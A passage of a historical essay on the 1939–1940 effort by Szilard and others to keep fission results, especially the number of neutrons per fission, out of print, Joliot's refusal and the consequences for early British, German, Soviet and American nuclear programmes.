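Wigner wrote to his brother-in-law, the Cambridge theorist Paul Dirac, enclosing Szilard's February letter to Joliot and asking Dirac to back Blackett. He admitted that the Americans, though very willing to cooperate, realised that their interests might suffer if they were the only ones to hold back. Weart records no answer from Dirac.

The most eminent physicist they approached was Bohr, who was still in the United States. Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Weisskopf all discussed it with him, and he doubted most of their case. He did not think fission was likely to produce a devastating explosion. He also thought physicists would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep important results from military experts, and the subject was already public.

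Bohr nevertheless agreed to go along. He drafted a letter to his institute in Copenhagen, explaining that Columbia was organising the laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries" so that nobody could use their results catastrophically in a war. He wrote that if anyone at the institute was doing such work, they should cable him the results and wait for his answer before publishing. This was a more definite instruction than most of the others gave, but he apparently did not post the letter straight away. It would also have placed little burden on the institute, since Bohr's "if" suggests that he knew of no one there with such results.

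In the United States, the most urgent case was the group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, where Richard Roberts worked under Merle Tuve. The group had already published on neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after fission. When Szilard's friends approached them, they promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a friend of Szilard, also pledged secrecy, and Szilard kept him informed of the Columbia results.

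Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, probably heard of the plan when he visited New York on 3 April, but Weart does not report that he promised anything. The group also told John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put the group in touch with anyone else who took an interest in fission neutrons.

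By the first days of April, Szilard had agreement from the Carnegie group, Goldhaber, Blackett and Cockcroft, and, rather reluctantly, from Bohr. He still only hoped for the cooperation of the two British journals, Dirac and probably Lawrence. Weart's view that the attempt came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Most of the people who had agreed had no measurements of their own to withhold, so they gave up little by agreeing. The crucial results were at Columbia, where Fermi wanted to publish, and in Paris, where the physicists had not yet answered.

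### The cables from Paris

Joliot discussed the proposal at length with Halban and Kowarski. Around 5 April all three signed a reply saying that they had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They wrote that the proposal of 31 March was "very reasonable but comes too late", because they had learned the week before that Science Service had told the American press on 24 February about Roberts's work. They added that a letter would follow.

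Weisskopf had left New York, so Szilard answered for him. He said that Roberts's paper dealt with delayed neutrons, a harmless subject, and that Tuve's group had since promised to cooperate. Columbia had so far held its papers back. Szilard asked whether the French would delay theirs too, or whether they thought that everyone should now publish everything.

The question was oddly put, since it offered Joliot the answer that Szilard least wanted. Joliot gave that answer in his last cable, which he signed alone and which read, in Weart's translation, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards Joliot."

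The exact dates of the cables are uncertain. Weart puts Szilard's answer a day after the first French reply, about 6 April, but Szilard's own copy is dated 5 April. Joliot's last cable is undated in Szilard's file, and Weart places it on the same day as Szilard's answer in one passage and on 7 April in another. The order of the cables is clear, and they were probably all sent within about three days.

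According to Weart, the French sent *Nature* their second paper on 7 April, with an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. They must have been finishing it while they discussed whether to keep quiet.

### Why the French refused

Joliot gave Szilard his reasons in a letter of 19 April, less than two weeks after the last cable. He wrote that the request had embarrassed him very much, since he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's motives. But he explained that others besides his group and the people Szilard had warned were also working on the question, and that the scientific and popular press, in France and abroad, had quickly explained what fission could mean for energy. He said these were the only reasons for his answer.

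Weart gives a longer list, based on what members of the group recalled years later. One of his sources is Kowarski's 1967 testimony to an American board dealing with compensation for patents. Joliot was writing to a man he had just turned down, and may have left out whatever sounded selfish. Kowarski and his colleagues knew the outcome when they gave their accounts, and may have reshaped their memories over the decades.

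According to Weart, Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. But in April he told Szilard that he certainly agreed with "the principle of an agreement", though he may only have been polite. French physicists also stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September, so their dislike of secrecy was not absolute. Joliot's dislike of it probably made him ask for a better reason than Szilard had given him.

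The French could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an agreement without precedent. They had some reason for doubt. Fermi had written to Joliot in February that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and Weisskopf's cable mentioned only an "attempt" to get the British journals to cooperate.

The French team overestimated the number of their rivals, but they were right to doubt the pact. Weisskopf had told them that the American authors "agreed" to wait. They could not have known that Fermi had wanted to publish ever since the French note came out, or that the *Physical Review* already had a publication date for Szilard and Zinn's letter.

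Joliot wrote that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory that could take up the question. Taken literally, this would have included laboratories in Germany, the country Szilard wanted to keep the research from. If Joliot meant only the laboratories outside the dictatorships, Szilard's friends were already trying to meet his condition, and Joliot's own laboratory was the most important one that had not joined.

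As far as the French knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. Weart thinks the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. This was a fairer objection to the cable than to the plan, which by then had some distinguished supporters.

Fermi would hardly have signed, but Bohr might have, and his name would have mattered to the French. Halban had worked for more than a year with Frisch, who was at Bohr's institute. Bohr had also once helped Joliot. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview* (2018), when other physicists at a Solvay Conference dismissed the Joliot-Curies' results, Bohr took the couple aside and urged them to continue the work that led to their Nobel Prize. Szilard did not mention Bohr when he answered the French in April,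 though a cable signed by Bohr might have been his best argument.

The French feared that if somebody else published first, they would have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. Joliot had also come second before, when he and his wife produced evidence of the neutron and the positron without recognising either, and other physicists explained both. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Weart describes Joliot dancing around the room when the couple discovered artificial radioactivity, because this time they were not too late.

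The race in 1939 was just as close. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (1964), Kowarski estimated that one of the group's two experiments on secondary neutrons beat Fermi by eight days and the other came eight days after him. Kowarski had a good deal at stake. He was 32, had done nearly five years of unpaid research, and was living on two-thirds of a scholarship and his pay as Joliot's secretary. Joliot also went to Brussels and reached some preliminary agreements on future industrial work with Union Minière, the company that mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, though Kowarski does not say when.

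Joliot left all this out of his letter, but it probably mattered a great deal in his decision. The pact would have protected the date of a French discovery, but it would have kept Joliot from showing the discovery to anyone who might pay for the next step.

The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but they believed that nobody would build a bomb for many years, if ever, and that power from reactors would come much sooner. Kowarski said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that by late March or April they were working out how to turn a chain reaction that dies away into one that grows. They joked about whether they would win the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry first, and somebody would suggest the peace prize, because war would become impossible.

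The Paris group did not expect to see a bomb soon. Fermi and Bohr shared this view, which was reasonable given what physicists then knew. But it made Szilard's proposal unattractive to the group, because he was asking its members to risk their scientific credit, and perhaps their funding, over a weapon they thought was distant.

The French doubted that manuscripts could circulate among four countries without copies reaching Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway. Bohr and Fermi had raised much the same objection. It was sensible, and there was little evidence that physicists could keep a secret. In February Szilard had assured Joliot that everyone in America had been discreet enough to keep the idea of a chain reaction out of the newspapers, but three weeks later Science Service included it in a press release that quoted Fermi.

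The newspapers had reported only the general idea, not the number of neutrons per fission, which Szilard had argued to Fermi was still worth keeping secret. But neither Szilard nor Weisskopf explained this distinction in the cables, so Joliot could answer them by pointing to the newspapers.

The French complained, rightly, that Szilard had never sent the cable he promised in February. That may excuse their first paper, but it cannot explain why they refused in April, after they had received Weisskopf's cable.

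### The Science Service mistake

The French mentioned only one event in their first reply, the Science Service release of 24 February, and their reading of it was based partly on a mistake. Robert Potter, a science writer who kept in touch with the Columbia physicists and shared their excitement, wrote the release about Roberts's delayed neutrons. He headlined the possibility of an explosive chain reaction but cautioned that the delayed neutrons might be too few to sustain one. He also quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly there.

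In its release of 16 March on the French paper in *Nature*, the agency misstated how the two discoveries were related. It called the French result "a confirmation of" the Carnegie announcement and said that both groups had seen "the same important reaction". But Roberts had seen a small after-effect of fission, while the French had found the neutrons that come out at the moment of fission and might carry a chain reaction. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this release. If so, they read that Americans had made their discovery three weeks before them. They would also have concluded that the most important facts were already coming out in America, just as Americans were asking them to keep quiet.

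The release probably made the French more suspicious and gave them a convenient reason to refuse, but they would most likely have refused without it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives the publication of a single letter in the *Physical Review*, presumably Roberts's, as one apparent reason for Joliot's refusal. The French cable supports this explanation. However, Szilard corrected the mistake at once, and Joliot still replied that everyone should publish. Joliot did not mention Roberts in his letter of 19 April either.

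The French had never promised secrecy, so their refusal was a defection only in the game-theory sense of choosing not to cooperate, not in the ordinary sense of breaking their word. They published their first paper after a letter in which Szilard said that he might ask them for something later. When he and Weisskopf did ask, the French discussed the request and replied within days, stating their views plainly. Szilard had more reason than anyone to be bitter, but he wrote fairly in *America 1938 through November 1940*, part of a typescript of his recollections, that Joliot had "declined to cooperate".

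Joliot and his colleagues deserve some criticism for their haste. They knew from Szilard's February letter why the number of neutrons worried him, and they knew that Columbia was holding its papers. They could have held back their estimate for a few weeks to find out who else had joined, at some risk to their priority. But they sent it to *Nature* at about the time of their last cable, before writing the letter they had promised. When Joliot did write, he enclosed the manuscript and apologised that it was too late to add a reference to Szilard's work.

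### Pegram decides

Szilard still wanted Columbia to withhold its results on its own, hoping that Joliot would then have to agree. Others at Columbia argued that restricting publication was futile and a breach of scientific custom. Rabi, who had taken the danger seriously in February, told Szilard that nobody else in the Columbia group wanted to hold the papers back. He warned Szilard that his position would become difficult and eventually impossible if he persisted.

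Szilard's position was weak to begin with. He was trying to hold up the work of Columbia's leading nuclear physicist while he was only a guest of the department. Pegram confirmed that status in a letter on 6 April, during the exchange with Paris, and enclosed a card that would get Szilard a key to the outer door.

After putting off the decision for some time, Pegram decided to publish. He later told Szilard that Rabi had played a part. Rabi had visited Goldhaber in Urbana, Illinois, and found that he knew all about the neutron experiments. Rabi concluded that the news had already spread that far and that there was no point in keeping it secret.

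Goldhaber knew because Szilard had written to him, and he had promised to tell nobody. He talked to Rabi only because he took Rabi to be part of the Columbia effort. Rabi had therefore mistaken a conversation within the pact for a leak. The mistake was easy to make, because the plan called for a growing number of people in other cities to know the results, and nobody outside Szilard's circle seems to have had a list of them. Weart adds that Pegram did not realise how many physicists Szilard and his friends had won over. Pegram judged the plan without knowing this because Szilard had arranged most of it through private letters and conversations.

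Szilard complained in *The Intellectual Migration* that Pegram had decided on a "false premise". But Szilard's own cable to Joliot from April 1939 suggests a simpler cause, because he wrote that "having received your cable", Columbia had decided to publish the papers it had sent to the *Physical Review*. The cable is better evidence than a story that Szilard heard from Pegram and dictated twenty years later. Rabi's mistake may have helped to persuade Pegram. But even if Rabi had understood why Goldhaber knew, Pegram would probably not have asked Fermi to stay silent while Joliot published.

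The *Physical Review* printed both Columbia letters in its 15 April issue, only two weeks after the date first set for Szilard and Zinn's letter. *Nature* published the French estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April.

Szilard did not answer Joliot's letter until 5 July. He regretted that it had not been possible to arrange "a universally accepted policy", but wrote that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he thought physicists might still be able to halt certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense".

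## What the French results set in motion in 1939

On 22 April 1939, Halban, Joliot and Kowarski reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, the number Szilard had most wanted to keep secret. Within a week, British and German officials were trying to secure uranium.

### How the French got 3.5

The group's March letter only had to show that a uranium solution contained extra neutrons far from the source. To work out how many neutrons each fission released, they needed the total number of neutrons in the solution. They measured the density of slow neutrons at several distances along a line from the source. They then multiplied each reading by the square of the distance, because a shell of water twice as far out has four times the area, and added up the results. The total was about 5 per cent higher with uranium than without it.

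This method is accurate only if neutrons spread evenly in every direction. When the difference is only 5 per cent, a slightly lopsided arrangement can distort the result. In their next experiment, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard avoided the problem by filling their tank with a solution of manganese sulphate. Manganese becomes radioactive in proportion to the slow neutrons present, so they could find the total for the whole tank by measuring the solution's radioactivity.

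The 5 per cent was also a net figure, because uranium absorbs slow neutrons as well as producing new ones. The French had to estimate the absorption and add it back. Then they had to divide the number of new neutrons by the number of fissions, which depended on uranium's fission cross section, and nobody knew the cross section well. For example, if uranium produced 70 new neutrons in 28 fissions, the true figure would be 2.5 per fission, but a cross section that implied only 20 fissions would give 3.5.

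In *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*, Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017) give the French result as 3.5 ± 0.7 and note that the group knew little about the relevant cross sections. They put the precise value at 2.41, well below the French range.

The error made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Even at 2.8 neutrons per fission, the low end of the French range, only 36 per cent would have to cause another fission, compared with half at the Columbia group's estimate of two. Weart writes that the letter convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. They were right, but the margin for losing neutrons was narrower than they thought. That summer Anderson, Fermi and Szilard found that uranium emitted about 1.5 neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbed. At that rate, a chain reaction would die out if it lost more than one neutron in three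 to anything other than the uranium.

Columbia's letters, with the better estimate, had come out in the *Physical Review* a week before the French letter came out in *Nature*. But Badash and colleagues think that European physicists saw *Nature* sooner, and so saw the less accurate and more alarming number first.

### Britain

George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College, London, and Lawrence Bragg, who had succeeded Rutherford at Cambridge, thought the French letter vitally important. They put the chance of a uranium power source at about even. An explosive seemed much less likely, but they thought somebody had to look into it. Thomson warned the government, and on 26 April, four days after the letter appeared, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

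Union Minière, the company Joliot had been negotiating with, had little uranium in stock. Its president promised to tell the British if anyone showed unusual interest in it. Thomson began experiments in London, and Mark Oliphant did the same in Birmingham.

The French letter clearly prompted this work, but it soon slowed. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb. Lindemann, who rarely agreed with Tizard, thought the same, and on 5 August his friend Winston Churchill passed this opinion on to the Secretary of State for Air. When war came, British physicists had more urgent work. Uranium research was close to being abandoned until the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Peierls calculated how little uranium-235 a bomb would need. They relied little on the French number, which concerned slow neutrons in natural uranium.

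### Germany

Two groups of German scientists approached their government separately. One was at Göttingen, where Wilhelm Hanle gave a colloquium talk on a "uranium burner" that would produce energy. His superior, Georg Joos, then wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which controlled the universities. The ministry chose Abraham Esau, the head of the national standards laboratory, to lead a conference on 29 April. Those present decided to collect all the uranium in Germany. Esau stopped exports of uranium compounds and opened talks to get radium from the Joachimsthal mines in newly occupied Czechoslovakia. The physicists involved became known informally as the Uranverein, or uranium club, a name later used for the army's wartime project.

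In Hamburg, the physical chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April to suggest that uranium might make an explosive. In a 1967 interview quoted in Kant's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002), Harteck explained that German scientists got no support for pure research, but "the War Office had the money and so we went to them."

Weart and Badash and colleagues both write that the French letter of April prompted these approaches, but both cite the same book, David Irving's *The Virus House* (1967), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The dates make this possible but leave little time. The issue of *Nature* was dated a Saturday, and Harteck and Groth wrote on the Monday. For Joos, everything from the talk to the conference had to happen within a week. The April letter may have spurred people who had been thinking about chain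 reactions since the French letter of 18 March, or earlier. Hahn and Strassmann had suggested in February that a splitting nucleus might give off neutrons.

German officials were slower to follow up. Kant describes the first Uranverein, under the Reich Research Council, as not very effective. The army collected information but at first seemed uninterested, and Harteck waited until 22 August for a positive answer. In June, Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published a long review in *Die Naturwissenschaften*. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in "an exceedingly violent explosion". He also wrote a popular version for a newspaper. According to Kant, the army decided to take up uranium more seriously in August, after this article appeared.

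Kurt Diebner, the army's expert on nuclear physics, had already set up a small research office, although his superiors were sceptical. When war broke out, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted solely to fission. In September the army pushed the Research Council aside and used military call-up orders to summon physicists to two meetings in Berlin.

In April the French probably prompted the first official interest in a German project, but the army's later takeover owed at least as much to Flügge and the war. Flügge drew on foreign work, including the results from Paris, but he published his own conclusions openly in June, and was no more inclined to secrecy than Joliot had been in April.

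### The Soviet Union

The evidence for a Soviet link is weaker. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist in Leningrad, and several others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time. Weart says only that news of the French work may have prompted them.

Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists were reacting to Joliot's team. They cite a story about the theorist Igor Tamm, who reportedly asked some students whether they knew what "this new discovery" meant, then told them it meant a bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. But he may have been talking about fission itself.

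Soviet physicists hardly needed the French number to see that nuclear energy might be possible. When Lev Landau was asked in 1934 whether it was science fiction, he said that if somebody found a neutron reaction that released secondary neutrons, "one is all set". The French reported such a reaction in March 1939. Their April letter may have made Kurchatov's case more persuasive to officials, but there is no good evidence that it gave him the idea.

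### Paris

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski also acted on their result, filing patents in the first days of May on producing power from a chain reaction and on nuclear explosions. They expected power to come long before bombs, but evidently took explosions seriously enough to patent them.

They and their colleagues also kept publishing. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) published *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* in *Nature*. They wrote that the number of neutrons made a self-sustaining reaction seem possible, and warned that a system rich in uranium might explode. Francis Perrin, who had joined the group, wrote in a French journal about the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that would keep a reaction going.

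With Perrin, the three men then tried to detect neutrons multiplying. They put a neutron source at the centre of a copper sphere, sank the sphere in water, and filled it in turn with water, uranium oxide and a mixture of the two. From the number of slow neutrons inside and outside the sphere, they concluded that the uranium gave off about eight neutrons for each neutron from the source that slowed down and caused a fission. One fission could not produce so many, so some of the new neutrons must have split further nuclei. The group had shown that one fission could lead to another, although the chain died out without the source.

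If Joliot had accepted the proposed pact, he would have had to withhold all this work as well as the number of neutrons. The later papers would have helped a rival at least as much as that number, because they dealt with how large a reactor had to be and how to keep its chain reaction under control.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they tracked him down at a cottage on Long Island. Szilard explained the chain reaction to him, and Einstein agreed to write to a member of the Belgian cabinet. Szilard then sought advice on how to proceed, which led him to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House. Sachs offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt.

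Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August, and Einstein signed it. Einstein told the president that in the past four months the work of Joliot in France and of Fermi and Szilard in America had made a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium probable. He warned that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The German measures of April, which the French letter had probably helped bring about, had given Szilard his best evidence that Germany was interested.

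Szilard was citing results he had tried to keep out of print, including his own. But he would almost certainly have gone to the government even if Joliot had not published, because he had his own measurements and had feared a German bomb since January. Publication helped him mainly by giving Einstein some evidence that a sceptical official could check.

Einstein asked Roosevelt only to appoint someone who would keep officials informed, help secure uranium ore and look for private money and equipment. Sachs waited until 11 October, when he thought the president would have time to listen. Roosevelt then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the army's representative argued that morale, not new weapons, won wars. Wigner suggested that in that case the army could manage on a smaller budget,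 and the officer snapped, "All right, you'll get your money." The physicists received 6,000 dollars early in 1940.

Roosevelt heard of the chain reaction nearly six months after the French published their number, whereas British and German officials had acted within a week. American physicists had known about secondary neutrons as early as the French had. The US Navy had shown some interest after Fermi's talk in March, before the French published their number. It offered the Carnegie Institution $1,500 for research, and the institution declined the money but agreed to do the work. How fast a government responded seems to have depended less on what its physicists knew than on whether one of them could get an official to listen.

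### What was already public

Weart argues that the French publication prompted official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, also credits it with starting several national programmes. The best evidence for this view is that scientists in London, Göttingen and Hamburg all approached their governments within a few days of one another, apparently without any consultation between the two countries. Fission had been public for three months by then, so it is unlikely that they all acted in the same week for unrelated reasons.

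But the letter was only one of the public's sources on uranium that spring, and the idea of a uranium bomb did not depend on the French number. At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington at the end of April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. The *Washington Post* reported that physicists were debating whether experiments would "blow up 2 miles of the landscape". On 5 May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. This was nonsense, as more cautious physicists had said the week before.

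Many laboratories were also working on fission. The Science Bookstore's *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission 1934-1940* (2013) counts 133 references in the survey that Louis Turner of Princeton published in January 1940. Some predate the discovery of fission, but a total of about a hundred papers in the first year after it is plausible.

Some of these laboratories could have counted neutrons. Weart believes that only Paris and Columbia were looking for them in early 1939, but Ernest Lawrence's letters, which Badash and colleagues quote, suggest that Berkeley was too. In early February Lawrence told colleagues that Alvarez was looking for neutrons from fission there, "for obvious reasons". C. P. Snow, a scientist and novelist who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, wrote in September that there was no secret to keep, because every large laboratory would get the same results.

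*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Ord (2022), takes a similar view of the idea behind the bomb. Only two people, Szilard and Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became known. Afterwards Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Ord concludes, correctly, that there was no way to contain the news after 22 April, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could have contained it the day before.

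### How long silence could have lasted

If Joliot had accepted Weisskopf's proposal at the start of April and Columbia had also withheld its papers, physicists everywhere would still have known from the March letter that fission released neutrons. They would not have known how many neutrons each fission released, but anyone with a strong neutron source and some skill could have tried to measure the number.

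The French took about ten weeks from their first fission experiments, in late January, to the letter they sent on 7 April. If a laboratory outside the pact had started when it read the March letter and worked just as fast, it would have had its own figure for the neutrons released per fission by the end of May. With two weeks for printing, that figure would have appeared around 10 June, seven weeks after the French one. A laboratory that took twice as long would have published in the second half of August, about four months after the French.

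A delay of two to four months is therefore a reasonable but rough guess. It could have been shorter if someone had talked, and the Columbia group had already shown how easily that could happen. It could also have been much longer, because there is little sign that anyone outside Berkeley was trying to count the neutrons, and Berkeley might have joined the pact. In September the war stopped most publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany. If the neutron count had stayed out of print until then, European governments might have kept it secret for years, though each country's own physicists could still have measured it.

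Even four months would have mattered less than it sounds, because the German army did not take over uranium research until August and September, and the first Uranverein had achieved little by then. But without the April letters, Flügge might have had less to review, and the army might have had no file on uranium when his article appeared. German physicists would also have entered the war less sure that a chain reaction was possible, at a time when their research was competing with every other weapon for money and men.

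The French letter also led Thomson to warn the British government, and Britain was asking about Belgian uranium three days before the German conference met. If the French had kept their number secret, the British might have missed that warning. The proposed pact would have reduced this risk, because laboratories in Britain would have received the French manuscript privately. Thomson could then have heard of it from Blackett or Cockcroft, while Harteck and Joos would have had to wait for somebody to repeat the experiment.

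## How American physicists came to censor themselves in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain withheld work on fission and on anything else with even a remote military use. It took a few weeks for publication to stop, and a French journal still printed the Paris group's experiment with Perrin in October. Weart writes that publication went on almost as before in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries. A physicist in Berlin could follow American work on uranium while revealing little of his own.

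### A committee that left it to the physicists

Szilard hoped that the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which Roosevelt had set up in October under Lyman Briggs, would do something about this. He wrote to Briggs with an addition to his old plan, arguing that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves made a sacrifice by not publishing, and that nobody should ask this of them without "some compensation". He suggested supplementing their university salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from the younger physicists at Columbia.

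This version of the plan was the first to consider how secrecy would harm physicists at the start of their careers, but money could not replace the publications they needed to get their next posts. The fund had no chance anyway, since the committee took until February just to release the $6,000 it had promised. Szilard later called it incredible that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

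Briggs treated uranium as secret mainly when he was deciding whom to invite to meetings. In the spring of 1940 Alexander Sachs, who had carried Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, asked Briggs to invite Szilard and Fermi to the next meeting. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, Briggs replied that "these matters are secret" and that he did not think the two should come. Sachs was furious, because they had produced the figures the committee was going to discuss. Szilard thought it was a misunderstanding and that Briggs and Sachs had different meetings in mind. Both physicists attended the meeting on 27 April.

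Szilard raised censorship at the meeting. In Weart's account, the only reply came from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, the director of the Naval Research Laboratory, who suggested that the scientists working on uranium might get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves. Weart is a little hard on Briggs, who also asked Szilard to delay publishing a paper. But Szilard already favored censorship, and the committee sent no such request to the journals or to other laboratories.

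### Szilard's paper on a graphite reactor

The paper Briggs wanted delayed had begun as Szilard's reply to the French. Around the start of February 1940, Szilard received a reprint of their October article and concluded that a mixture of uranium and water came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He thought replacing the water with graphite would be enough to sustain one. Over lunch he asked Fermi what he had made of the article. Fermi said "Not much", and Szilard went home and wrote up his own calculations.

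Szilard called the paper *Divergent Chain Reactions in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon* (a divergent reaction is one that grows). In it he described in detail how a reactor of uranium and graphite would behave, and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. Weart believes that the paper, if published, would have greatly stimulated reactor research in several countries. Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a short version on 6 February and the full one on the 14th. When he sent the short version, he asked the editor, John Tate, to have the printers wait for a telegram from him.

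Weart describes this as the one step entirely within Szilard's power. Szilard also used the paper as a threat, telling Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action on uranium. Einstein passed the message on to Sachs in a letter of 7 March, and a week later Sachs forwarded it to Roosevelt. The president replied that the committee had better meet again, which helped bring about the meeting of 27 April.

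Szilard probably would not have carried out the threat. If the White House had ignored him, he would have had to back down or publish a guide to building a reactor, which anyone in Germany could read. In April he told Tate that he was anxious for the manuscript not to go to print until he had definitely heard that the administration did not object.

Tate had accepted the paper by then and wanted only a shorter version. On 23 May Szilard wrote to him again, saying that Briggs had asked for a delay and that the paper might not appear for some time. He warned Tate to expect more papers on the subject, some from authors who would not ask for a delay, and said this might raise questions of principle. He proposed to consult his colleagues and then take the matter to Briggs.

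### Anderson's thesis and the absorption of carbon

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which the printers had already set in type. The thesis dealt with how uranium absorbs neutrons, which anyone designing a reactor would need to know. Anderson was the sort of physicist Szilard had described to Briggs, and he held back his thesis without any fund to compensate him.

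Carbon seemed the only practical moderator, so Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile spent part of the government's money on graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found an absorption cross section of about 3 millibarns, roughly a hundredth of that of the hydrogen in ordinary water. On average, a slow neutron in pure graphite bounces off well over a thousand nuclei before one absorbs it. A neutron from fission needs only a little over a hundred collisions to slow down, so graphite would slow nearly all fission neutrons without absorbing them.

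This was encouraging, but it did not prove that a reactor would work. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, records that Sachs told the White House on 15 May that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than people had thought. According to a more cautious summary that Smyth quotes, the spring's experiments had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, and were still further from disproving it. Fermi could reasonably regard the cross section of carbon, an ordinary element, as a routine measurement.

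Szilard went to Fermi's office and suggested that they not make the value public. Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled, and thought the idea absurd. Szilard saw that he could say nothing more. When Szilard next dropped in, Fermi told him that George Pegram had come to see him and thought they should not publish the value. Szilard recalled that "secrecy was on" from then, as Fermi kept the value to himself.

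Pegram had decided the opposite way in April 1939, and neither Szilard nor Weart explains why he changed his mind. Since then, he had taken Szilard's paper to Washington to show to Bowen, and he had been present when Bowen suggested that physicists censor themselves. By the time of that meeting, according to Smyth, Americans had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Joliot had also stopped publishing, so the Columbia physicists no longer had to fear that physicists in Paris would publish the same number first.

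Weart thinks that if Fermi had published the value for carbon, it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German physicists later measured the same quantity and got it wrong. Szilard had failed to persuade Fermi to withhold it, but Fermi gave way to the head of his department, still without agreeing, much as he had given way to a majority vote in Washington the year before.

### Turner's letter on uranium-238

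On 27 May Louis Turner of Princeton, who had surveyed the literature on fission that January, sent Szilard a copy of "Atomic Energy from U238", a letter he had written for the *Physical Review*. Until then physicists had treated uranium-238 as a nuisance because it absorbed neutrons, but Turner asked what it turned into after absorbing them.

A nucleus of uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which is unstable. One of its neutrons changes into a proton, making it element 93, and then another does the same, making it element 94. Turner predicted that neutrons would split element 94, now called plutonium, which nobody had yet made.

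Turner had not seen what this meant for a bomb. Plutonium, unlike uranium-235, is a different element from uranium-238, so a chemist can separate the two by ordinary means. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Until then, a natural uranium reactor had looked like a source of power that could not be made into a practical weapon, but if Turner was right, it would also produce an explosive. This made Szilard's calculations, Anderson's thesis and the value for carbon more dangerous.

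Turner thought his speculation was too wild to do any harm, but said that someone else should judge. He also complained that the principle behind the secrecy was hard to work out, since newspapers had just given so much space to the separation of uranium isotopes. The complaint was fair, because Szilard was writing letters without any agreed principle to follow. Szilard answered on 30 May that his own paper was secret, which, as Weart observes, implied that an official move to withhold papers was under way. That was an exaggeration, since Briggs had only asked him for a delay. Turner either believed it or was willing to accept it, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold his letter.

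### Neptunium

The *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 published "Radioactive Element 93", a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the element, later named neptunium, at Berkeley by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had found the first and most essential step in Turner's series, and the journal published their result while it was still holding the letter in which Turner explained why that step mattered.

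McMillan had come across the new element by accident. He had set out to measure how far the fragments of a splitting uranium nucleus travel, a purpose he called "not very profound" in his Nobel lecture. When he exposed a thin layer of uranium to neutrons, the fragments flew out, but a radioactive substance stayed behind, half of which decayed in about two days. Because it had stayed in the layer, it was probably not a fission fragment.

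To get a purer sample, McMillan let a uranium compound settle out of a liquid onto sheets of bakelite, an early plastic, and bombarded it. He then scraped off the layer and measured the decay of what was left. The decay curve showed a single substance with a half-life of 2.3 days. In the spring of 1940, he and Abelson identified it as element 93.

According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson failed to connect their work on elements beyond uranium with the problem of fission. The mistake is easy to understand, because physicists had been looking for such elements since 1934, years before anyone knew of fission, and McMillan was studying the part of the uranium that had not split.

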